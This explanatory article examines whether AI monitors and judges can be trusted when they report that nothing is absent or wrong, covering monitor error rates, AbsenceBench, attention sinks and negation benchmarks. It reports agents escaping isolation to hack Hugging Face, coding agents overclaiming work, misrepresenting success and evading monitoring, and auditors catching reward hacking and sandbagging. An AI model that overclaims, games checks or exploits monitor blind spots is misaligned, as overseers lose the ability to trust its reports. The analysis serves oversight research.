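# Reporting absence: whether AI systems can be trusted when they say that nothing was found, omitted or done

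## What it means to report that something is absent

An absence report states that something is not there, was not found in a search, or was not done. People who oversee AI systems depend on these reports, which other AI systems increasingly write. One example involves an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools to open files, run commands and send messages. The software around the agent logs every call and result. When the agent has finished, a second language model, the monitor, reads the log and reports "no unsafe action occurred" to someone who usually will not open the log.

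Companies already work this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer among the layers that monitor the company's internal agent traffic. Outside investigators also use AI reviewers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents that should have run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and METR's small team had AI systems read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects METR's warnings about its findings, including that the analysis agents may have made errors nobody caught. The news site Semafor describes a case in which one analysis agent failed to mark an attacker's use of stolen credentials clearly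 as malicious, and another AI analyst then suggested that even this mild account might overstate the concern.

### Four tasks under one word

"No unsafe action occurred" looks like one judgment. To get it right, the monitor has to manage four different things.

An AI system that reports absence has to understand negated sentences. If an agent's instructions say "do not write to the live database", a monitor that misses the "not" will approve the writes it should block. Negation is only the usual way to state an absence, and a reader can understand it from the text alone. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, separate tests of this skill from tests that ask what a text leaves out, and note that language models struggle with both.

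An AI system that reports absence has to notice omissions, which are things that should be in a text, record or program and are not. A commission, by contrast, is something wrong that was added or altered, so a reviewer can point at it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk whose written procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before it pays a refund. In one kind of faulty run, the agent pays without doing so. The log contains the customer lookup and the refund but no eligibility check, and only a reader who knows the procedure will notice the gap. Omissions are common, at least in medicine. They made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits of clinical notes cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

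To report that something is absent, an AI system reading a log has to search for it and conclude that it does not exist. The system knows what to look for, such as a deleted backup or a leaked password, and finds no trace of it. Whether this shows that the thing does not exist depends on where the system looked and how complete the log was.

Finally, the monitor has to report its own work truthfully. A verdict on the whole log implies that the monitor read the whole log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies this task in coding agents that review sets of files. By the paper's definition, an agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. "I reviewed every file" contains no negative word, but it is also an absence report, because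 it means that the agent left no file unread. The agent's own record contains the evidence against a false report of this kind, which makes this failure quite different from overlooking a gap in someone else's text.

### Why "none" is harder to show than "some"

Suppose the agent did something unsafe at step 14. Anyone who wants to prove it shows step 14, and the argument is over. Nobody can show "no step was unsafe" in that way. With $S$ for the steps in scope and $U(x)$ for "step $x$ is unsafe", the two claims are

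$$\exists x \in S : U(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x \in S : \neg U(x).$$

One example proves the claim on the left, but a proof of the claim on the right has to cover everything in $S$.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for lists, answer keys and test suites. Let $S^*$ be the set of items that belong on a list and $\hat{S}$ the list that a model writes. A wrong inclusion is in $\hat{S}$ but not in $S^*$, and a reviewer can expose it by asking whether that item belongs. An omission is in $S^*$ but not in $\hat{S}$, so the reviewer has no item to ask about. To find it, the reviewer must work out what the list should have contained, which was the original task.

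An absence can still be proved. A patient reader can check every call in a log of forty tool calls, for example, though the work grows with the scope. Misses are harder to discover than false alarms. If a report wrongly flags step 14, someone checks that step and sees that nothing is wrong, but a miss gives nobody a reason to look. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in OpenAI's monitoring, people see only the interactions that appear problematic, and that the company acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitors miss on open-ended real traffic. One would expect this difficulty when people review only the flagged cases.

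Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, finds the same asymmetry in safety research as a whole. Most AI research demonstrates that a system can do something, whereas a safety claim concerns what the system will not do, even when someone tries to make it do so. Navaie therefore calls alignment an evidence-of-absence problem. A safety claim covers a practically unlimited range of future inputs, so no finite series of tests can check them all, and a run of tests without a failure only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. The monitor's claim is far more modest because it covers a single finished log.

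### Closed and open worlds

When a station timetable shows no train at 3:15, a traveller concludes that there isn't one. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever a list leaves out is false. Many computer systems use it. The programming language Prolog, for example, treats a statement as false when an attempt to prove it fails.

A detective's list of people witnesses saw near a house needs the opposite rule, because a gardener who is not on the list may still have been there. Under this rule, called the open-world assumption, anything the list leaves out is unknown.

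A reader cannot tell from the entries alone which rule applies. Min and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. They show the same titles each time, none of which contains the phrase. If the titles are the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the top twenty hits of a keyword search, the answer is still unknown, because a title that isn't shown might contain the phrase. A list that is complete for one question can still be too narrow for another.

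"No unsafe action occurred" and "I found no unsafe action in this log" are different reports. The first assumes a closed world, in which the log holds every action that matters. If the agent could also act outside the log, a monitor isn't justified in making the first report, even if it read every line correctly and every line was harmless.

### How to measure a monitor

Agent monitors read an agent's actions, its tool results and sometimes its written reasoning. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes them as returning a safety score, a risk judgment or a signal to intervene. If a monitor gives scores, its operator picks a threshold beyond which a transcript is flagged. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes two possible errors, raising an alarm on a safe sequence and failing to raise one on an unsafe sequence, which match the two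 error types of classical statistics.

Recall, $r$, is the share of real faults that the monitor flags, so it misses a share $1-r$. The false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of faultless items that it flags anyway. The base rate, $b$, is the share of all items that contain the fault. It depends on the traffic rather than the monitor, and in real traffic it tends to be small. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in around 2% of them.

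Lowering the threshold for flagging a problem raises both recall and false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate. Hall and Thompson report that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, their best AI auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). Mohammadi describes a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that flagged 99% of faulty runs but also flagged all 100 clean ones.

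To expose such a judge, researchers copy a correct run and put one known fault into the copy, keeping the original as its clean twin. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, made 416 faulty runs from the logs of agents that work with a simulated hospital record system. Each contained a single fault, such as a dose ten times too high. If a judge flags both the faulty copy and its clean twin, the fault did not cause the flag.

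The paired flag difference turns this into a number. Over $n$ pairs, let $n_{10}$ be the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy and $n_{01}$ the pairs in which it flags only the clean twin. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{n},$$

which equals the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the flag rate on their twins. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect. Mohammadi's small judge gets $-0.012$. When Ghafouri showed judges only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their difference on errors that leave the answer unchanged was $-0.01$.

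For judges that give scores, Fox and colleagues use paired discrimination, which is how often the judge scores the faulty item below its clean twin, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance. (Confusingly, Mohammadi and Ghafouri use the same name for the flag difference, where 0.5 is a respectable result.) For a judge that answers only yes or no, paired discrimination is $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the flag difference, so the two measures carry the same information. Both require the clean twin, which nobody has in real use. Fox and colleagues therefore treat paired discrimination as a ceiling on what a judge could do and report the judge's flag rates on single notes separately.

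### What a clean report is worth

The person who reads "no unsafe action occurred" wants to know how likely it is that this log contains a fault anyway. Of all transcripts, a share $b(1-r)$ are faulty and slip through, and a share $(1-b)(1-f)$ are faultless and rightly pass. Together these are the cleared transcripts, so

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

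Take 2,000 transcripts of which 100 are unsafe, and a monitor with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 155 | 1,845 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,845 cleared transcripts, 40 (2.2%) are unsafe. The monitor is right about 60 unsafe and 1,805 safe transcripts, or 93.25% of the total. A program that prints "safe" every time is right 95% of the time.

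By accuracy, then, the empty program wins. But its "safe" leaves the reader where they started, at a 5% chance of a fault, while the monitor's "safe" brings the chance down to 2.2%. Of these two systems only the monitor carries information. The same formula in terms of odds shows where the information comes from:

$$\text{odds of a fault after a clean report} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

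A clean report multiplies the odds that the judge's target is present by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, where $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Here that factor is 0.42. When recall equals the false-alarm rate, the factor is 1 and the report provides no evidence, whether the judge flags every transcript, none of them or every other one.

A low base rate can hide this. If only 2% of transcripts are unsafe, then only 2% of those cleared by the program that always prints "safe" will be unsafe. That looks slightly better than the working monitor's 2.2% in the example, even though the program checks nothing. A low rate of unsafe transcripts among those cleared is therefore not evidence that they were checked.

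A larger share of alarms is also false when faults are rare. In the example, only 60 of the 155 flags are real. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to real faults if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were. Operators who tire of false alarms will want a stricter threshold, which will miss more real faults.

The weakest part of the calculation is the recall, $r$. The 60% has to come from a test, usually one with planted faults, and recall on the faults that matter may be much lower. If it were 20%, 80 of the 1,885 cleared transcripts (4.2%) would be unsafe, which is hardly better than having no monitor, and the wording of the clean reports would be the same as at 60%.

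Researchers differ on why AI systems miss what is absent. One explanation is that the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates pieces of text to one another, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Others are that training data seldom include statements about what is absent, that an open question gives the model no list of what should be there, that some records are too incomplete to rule anything out, and that some agents report more checking than they did.

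## The view that a gap gives the model nothing to attend to

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that the best language models of early 2025 were surprisingly bad at identifying which line had been deleted from a poem, even when given both versions. The researchers suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which works by matching pieces of text, because a deletion leaves no piece to match. If they are right, the weakness comes from a design that nearly all current language models share, and it also affects a monitor that reads a log for skipped steps.

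### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from some positions in the text to others.

For every token, a head computes three new vectors. The query encodes what information would be useful at this position. The key encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the value is the information itself. To update token $i$, the head compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point. It does so with a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way:

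$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores $s_{ij}$ moderate. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head's output $y_i$ is the weighted average of the values $v_j$, using those weights.

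If three tokens have scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first gets 98.7% of the weight, so the output is almost exactly its value. If nothing matches well and all three scores are 0, each token gets one third of the weight. Scores of −5 for all three indicate a much worse match, but each token still gets one third, because the factor $e^{-5}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The head therefore outputs the same average in both cases. Softmax only compares the candidates with one another, so it cannot by itself signal that none of them is a good match.

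This is why additions and deletions might differ. A line that someone adds to a poem has its own keys, and a query can match them. When someone deletes a line, no key in the shortened copy represents the deletion. The lines on either side remain, but each is an ordinary line of the poem.

### AbsenceBench

The benchmark has 4,302 items. Each gives the model an original and a copy that lacks about 10% of the lines, and the model has to list exactly the missing ones. Some items are poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, and the prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation from memory. Others are sequences of numbers in rising, falling or random order. The rest are pull requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request proposes a change to a program and shows which lines would be added or removed, and the researchers deleted lines only from among these. The two versions together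 average 5,000 tokens, which is short for a language model.

Fu and colleagues score the answers by F1, which combines recall $R$ (here the share of the missing lines that the model lists) with precision $P$, the share of the listed lines that really are missing:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model that copied out the whole original would get a recall of 100%, but its precision would be only 10% and its F1 about 18%.

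Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average F1 of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. Both used a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model, scored 4.9% on poems, which is lower than it would have scored by copying out the poem. All these models are now old, and their scores are only of historical interest. Fu and colleagues' argument rests more on how the scores changed when they changed the task.

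The same Mixtral gets a perfect score at the same length on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text. To compare the two tasks directly, Fu and colleagues inserted extra lines into poems and pull requests as often as they had earlier deleted lines, and asked three models to list the additions. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Their scores on deletions were 56.9 points lower on average.

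The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially on poems and numbers, in a further experiment that varied the share of deleted lines from zero to a half. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion produces long missing stretches, which a model can copy out in one go, whereas scattered single deletions keep interrupting it. This would be a problem for oversight, where the typical omission is one skipped step in a long log. But part of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. A model that finds every missing line and wrongly adds five others scores 95% if 50 lines are missing and 67% if five are.

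On AbsenceBench, models' scores varied with input length even below 5,000 tokens, most clearly on poems. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, by contrast, models usually falter only beyond 100,000 tokens.

Thinking helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the two versions of the document combined. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing the original in their reasoning. That would fit their explanation, since a model that goes through the original line by line replaces one question about a gap with many questions about lines that exist. This method works only if the model has the original.

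### The marker test

If models fail because a gap contains nothing to attend to, putting something in the gap should help. Fu and colleagues tried marking every deletion with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underlines. The models still had to say which lines were missing. The table gives F1 in per cent for three models without thinking, and the middle column shows results for the worded marker.

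| Model and material | Deleted lines | Deleted lines, gaps marked | Inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poems | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pull requests | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, poems | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, pull requests | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poems | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, pull requests | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

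Every score rose, and Claude's on pull requests nearly doubled. The paper gives two figures for the average gain, 35.7% and 41.9%. The lower one averages over both markers and the higher one is for the worded marker alone. Both are relative gains and include the number sequences. (It is a coincidence that Claude's unmarked score on pull requests is also 35.7.)

This is the best evidence for the attention view, because the failure shrinks when the model is given what the explanation says is lacking. More broadly, Fu and colleagues ask whether anyone can rely on a language model as a judge if it can't notice missing information, since a judge has to recognise which of its criteria an answer fails to cover. They also suggest that false statements, misjudgments and oversights may share one cause, a weak grasp of what is not there.

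But besides giving the model a token to attend to, the marker shows where text is missing. The model can read the line before the marker, find that line in the original and copy out whatever comes next. It no longer has to compare the two documents, and the remaining search is much like the needle-in-a-haystack search these models had already mastered. The marker would therefore also help a model that attended to gaps perfectly well but kept losing its place when it compared two long texts.

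A fairer test would put the same neutral symbol between each pair of adjacent lines in the copy. Every gap would then contain a token, without marking which gaps were real. On Fu and colleagues' account, this should still help. It might not, because the copy already has a line break at every gap, and a line break is a token with its own key.

GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 50.4% on poems after the researchers had marked every gap, so it must have had some other difficulty as well, perhaps with looking up the right line or stopping at the end of the missing stretch. Fox and colleagues, who adopt the attention explanation for omissions in clinical notes, point out that the marker can't be used as a remedy because an evaluator who knew where to put it would already have the answer.

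The insertion control has a similar flaw. The extra lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt described the additions as being about Harry Potter characters. Such a line stands out in an old poem even to a reader who never looks at the original. The 56.9-point difference therefore combines the effect of adding lines rather than deleting them with the effect of the added lines looking out of place. Inserting lines from other poems of the same period would separate the two effects.

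Fu and colleagues did not compute error bars, because repeated runs would have cost too much. Over thousands of items, chance is unlikely to produce differences of 20 or 60 points, but the difference between first and second place could easily be noise. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick also have the same scores on pull requests, 46.8% with one marker and 36.5% with the other, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

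They also acknowledge that a simple program could solve the whole benchmark by comparing the two versions. An AI agent that can run code could use such a program, so a low score is weak evidence of what the agent would miss when it has both the original and suitable tools. Most overseers have no original, however. For example, a monitor that checks whether a customer-support agent skipped an eligibility check doesn't have a second log in which the check took place. Fu and colleagues expect omissions of that kind to be harder, and warn that a future model could solve AbsenceBench and still handle them badly.

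### How models get around softmax

Softmax does set a limit. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes it as an inability to abstain, because a head has to distribute its full weight even when nothing in the text is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that some researchers call this situation "attention underload".

Trained models have a workaround, which researchers call an attention sink. An attention head puts its surplus weight on one fixed token, usually the first in the text. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that this token's value vector shrinks to nearly zero, so the weight placed on it adds almost nothing to the output.

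Adding a sink to the earlier example separates the two cases that get the same weights under softmax alone. The sink is a fourth token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. When the other three tokens score (0, 0, 0), they keep 75% of the weight between them. When they score (−5, −5, −5), they keep 2% and the sink takes 98%, so the head outputs almost nothing.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax models need an attention sink to do one simple task. The model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put much of its weight on ordinary tokens where the trigger was absent, it could output zero only by shrinking the values of those tokens to nothing, and then it could not output their average when the trigger came. A one-layer model that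 solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever the trigger is absent. Models with more layers need a sink in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also proves that a variant of attention whose weights need not add up to 1 can do the task without any sink.

Heads in real models behave like this. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and another in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. So a head can behave differently when what it responds to is absent, despite softmax.

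Designers can also build the option in. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gives every head a learned sink score with no value attached, which has the same effect as the fourth token in the example. Wang trained small models with and without this addition. The sink score reduced the error in predicting text by 0.0185 nats (the standard unit for this error) at 10 million parameters and by 0.0103 at 350 million, where the uncertainty was almost as large as the gain. These improvements in general text prediction are modest, and they may not make a model better at finding omissions.

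This makes Fu and colleagues' explanation less direct but does not refute it. They argue that a gap has no key to attend to, but the missing line still has keys in the original, which the model can also read. The model has to establish that nothing in the copy matches that line, and a head with a sink can in principle output almost nothing when there is no match. Later layers must then turn that weak output into an answer, and the model has to repeat the check for up to a thousand lines. It could fail at any of these steps.

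### Attention features that encode absence

Researchers have also found signals for absence inside trained models. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal state into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern.

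One feature responds to "com" at the end of a web address. It becomes active when "://" appears earlier in the text, unless "twitter" also appears. "Twitter" draws attention away from "://", and its value lowers the feature's activation. An active feature therefore indicates both a web address and the absence of "twitter". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. By their lowest count, more than a quarter of the features in the first layer have one. To test whether the suppressing words cause the effect, they put such words in front of texts that normally activate the features. Activation fell, and each additional copy lowered it further.

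The evidence is limited because the researchers looked only at the strongest pair of interacting patterns for each feature, and ran the insertion experiment only on the first layer of a small, old model.

Image models have such signals too. *What is Missing?* (2026) calls them encoded absences and explains that the usual tools miss them. Those tools highlight what is in an image or generate an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, and neither method shows a concept whose absence activates the neuron. Researchers can find the concept by looking at images that contain it or by generating the image that activates the neuron least.

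These findings rule out the strongest version of the attention view, on which a transformer cannot represent absence at all. A transformer can do so by keeping a signal on until something switches it off. But that something is specific and learned in training, as with "no twitter", where the missing thing has a name. In AbsenceBench, the model has to set up such a check on the spot for every line of a document it may never have seen. In a log with a skipped step, the model may not have been told what to check for.

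### Newer scores

Nobody appears to have published AbsenceBench scores for a model released in 2026. In June 2026 the official AbsenceBench leaderboard, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed the original 14 models, with a top score of 71.2%.

One newer result comes from *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks. The researchers tested the format by having a coding agent rebuild several benchmarks, and they ran their version of AbsenceBench on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025. With the original prompts and no markers, the model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on number sequences and 44.7% on pull requests.

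On the first attempt, the model stopped following its instructions on long inputs and scored 71.3% over all items. The team then split the work into batches of 80, added checks for missing or misordered answers, and repeated some batches, which raised the score to 96.1%. Even with this help, near-perfect scores on poems are hard to reconcile with a limit built into attention, unless Anthropic changed how attention works between the two models. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic does not publish its models' architecture.

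The result for pull requests is more damaging to the attention view, even though the score is similar to the old ones. A model that could not attend to gaps should overlook deletions, but Claude 4 Sonnet listed 99.9% of the missing lines. Its F1 was low because only 29% of the lines it listed were missing. On average it listed 13 lines when fewer than four were missing. When Benjelloun and colleagues used a more general prompt, which did not tell the model to consider only changed lines, it listed 26 lines per item and its F1 fell to 23.4%.

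This makes the older pull-request scores harder to interpret. They lie between 17.3% and 40.0% for every model, while scores on poems range from 4.9% to 87.3%. If those models also listed too much, pull requests were hard for a reason that has little to do with gaps. F1 alone can't show whether they did, because both false alarms and misses lower it.

A monitor that listed too much would rarely issue a clean report. AbsenceBench has no test cases in which nothing was removed, so it doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly say that something is missing.

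The attention view would be hard to defend if an open-weight model with ordinary softmax attention, working without tools or written reasoning, found deleted lines as reliably as inserted lines of the same style. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on poems suggest that this may happen, but they come from a closed model and a run with repeated batches. Researchers could also train two models that differ only in whether their attention heads have a built-in way to abstain, and test both on AbsenceBench. If the two did equally well, softmax's inability to abstain would be an unlikely cause of the failures.

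## The view that training data seldom say what is absent: negation in text, images, video and sound

Models learn words like "no" and "without" from text, and people mostly write about what is there. If captions and web pages seldom mention what is missing, a model can do well in training while ignoring negation. On this view, models would misread absence even if their attention mechanism had no flaw.

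Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, make the best case that training data seldom include statements about what is absent. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who captions a photo of a dog and a cat therefore has no reason to add that there are no parrots. Kamath and colleagues found negation words in 0.8% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of images from the web. After reading a sample of 100 of these captions, they estimated that only 0.1% of all captions use negation to describe the picture. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

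People can describe absence when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid annotators to caption 100 photos using the instructions from COCO, a standard image dataset, and two of the captions contained a negation. When the instructions explicitly asked for negation, 52 did.

### How CLIP matches a caption to a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the standard example of a model that learned from captions. One network turns a picture into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The match between picture $j$ and caption $k$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u_j$ and $v_k$, which is 1 when they point the same way:

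$$S_{jk} = \frac{u_j \cdot v_k}{\lVert u_j \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}.$$

In training, CLIP gets a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ki}/\tau}} \right],$$

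where $\tau$ controls how heavily close competitors count. The loss is low when each picture matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and each caption matches its own picture better than the other pictures.

Suppose CLIP is training on a batch in which one caption is "a beach with no people" and the other images show things such as a sports car and a birthday cake. The word "beach" is enough to find the right picture. The "no" matters only if the batch also contains a crowded beach, and captions that mention an absence are so rare that CLIP has few chances to learn from them.

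The harm comes when someone later searches for an empty beach. As a toy example, suppose each vector has two numbers, one for "beach" and one for "people". A photo of an empty beach is (1, 0) and a photo of a crowded beach is (1, 1). If the text network ignores "no", the query "a beach with no people" becomes (1, 1). Its cosine is 1 with the crowded beach and 0.71 with the empty one, so the crowded beach comes up first, whereas the query "a beach", which becomes (1, 0), would put the empty one first.

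### NegBench

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found this behaviour in real models. Their benchmark, NegBench, has 79,239 examples in 18 task variations, drawn from photos, videos, chest X-rays and computer-generated images.

In the retrieval task, the model has to find a picture or video from a caption that also names something absent, such as "there's no fork". The absent thing is usually something people would expect in the scene. The score is the share of queries for which the right item is among the model's top five. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the correct description from four options. The correct description may be affirmative ("this image includes A"), negative ("does not include B") or both.

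The table gives percentage scores for CLIP and NegCLIP, a variant of CLIP with extra training on how words combine. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Model and medium | Retrieval, original captions | Retrieval, with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, photos (COCO) | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP, video (MSR-VTT) | 50.6 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| NegCLIP, photos (COCO) | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
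| NegCLIP, video (MSR-VTT) | 53.7 | 51.0 | 27.3 |

The retrieval scores fall only a little, because the rest of the caption still describes the right picture. But when Alhamoud and colleagues used pairs of generated images that differed by a single object, NegCLIP lost 23.0 points and ConCLIP, a variant trained specifically on negation, lost 18.0.

On one set of multiple-choice questions about photos, CLIP answered 82% correctly when the right description was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. A model that was merely confused by negation would guess and get about 25%, so a score of 3% implies a systematic error. For a photo of a dog, the right answer might be "this image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "this image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" picks the wrong one because it mentions a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias, although in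 these questions it makes the model choose a false denial.

(An appendix to the paper gives CLIP's overall score on these photos as 14.5%. That can't refer to the same questions. About a third of them have an affirmative answer, and 82% of a third is already 27%.)

Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 632 million parameters, did no better than the version with 86 million. Kamath and colleagues got a similar result with their own four-choice negation test, on which CLIP models of five sizes scored between 11.5% and 13.2%. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take an infeasible amount of computation.

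The medical results are worrying but harder to interpret. Alhamoud and colleagues asked two medical models whether a chest X-ray "shows" or "does not show" lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. BioMedCLIP scored 15.8 points lower than on a control question that asked it to choose between two conditions, and CONCH scored 33.2 points lower. The two questions therefore differ in more than the negation. CONCH is also a pathology model, built mostly for images of tissue under a microscope. Neither result shows how often an AI-written radiology report contains a false "no pneumonia". A model trained on real radiology reports would be a good test of the data view, because radiologists routinely write down what they did not find. If that model were just as bad at negation, rare negation in the training data could hardly be the cause.

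Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, applied NegBench's design to sound, with queries such as "a dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". Across eight versions of audio-matching models, the right recording ranked first for 34.1% of ordinary queries and 26.1% of negated ones on one dataset. On another, the drop was smaller, from 16.1% to 14.4%. On multiple-choice questions with a negative answer, accuracy was again far below chance.

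### Missing data or a missing incentive

LLaVA, a chat model, processes images with one of CLIP's image networks and text with a language model. It does much better than CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, so CLIP's image vectors must contain much of the information needed to answer them, and the failure lies mainly in how CLIP handles the caption. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that LLaVA benefits from a language model trained on many negated sentences.

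Kamath and colleagues' figures fit this view. The more often negation is used to describe pictures in a model's training data, the better the model does on their negation test.

| Model | Training examples with real negation | Accuracy on negation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.4% | 28.4–33.4% |
| Molmo | 3.2% | 38.4–41.3% |

But LLaVA and Molmo differ from CLIP in other ways. Both contain a language model already trained on ordinary text, and both learned to write answers instead of matching captions to pictures. Comparing three sets of training data isn't enough to separate these causes.

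Some evidence suggests that CLIP did learn something about negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's text network already encodes negation but barely uses it, and that shifting the network's internal state in the right direction makes the model respond to "no". Kuan and Lee tried a cruder correction on audio models, subtracting a fraction of the negated sound's vector from the whole caption's vector. This helped with multiple choice but hardly at all with retrieval.

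The rarity of negated captions is therefore only part of the explanation. The other part is that the task of matching images to captions seldom rewards a model for using what it learned from negated captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of them raises its scores, but this result is consistent with either part, because Alhamoud and colleagues' training data also included wrong captions that differed from the correct ones only in what they denied.

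### NegVQA and the U-shaped curve

Models that answer questions about images handle negation better than CLIP, but still not well. For *NegVQA* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions from existing image tests, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question has two answer options, and the negation swaps which one is right. In a check of 100 rewritten questions, 97 were correct.

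The 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored an average of 29.7 points lower on the negated questions. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. They call it the best model, although Molmo-72B scored 74.5% in their table. Humans scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors were on questions that need specialist knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also saw a hint of a U-shaped curve, in which larger models first do worse on negated questions and then better. Their explanation is that two abilities grow at different rates. Let $p$ be the chance that a model can answer the original question and $n$ the chance that it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated question is

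$$A = pn + (1-p)(1-n).$$

A model that always ignores "not" has $n = 0$ and scores $1-p$, so its score falls as it gets better at understanding the picture. More generally, a higher $p$ lowers the score whenever $n$ is below one half. If models learn to understand pictures before they learn negation, the score falls and then rises.

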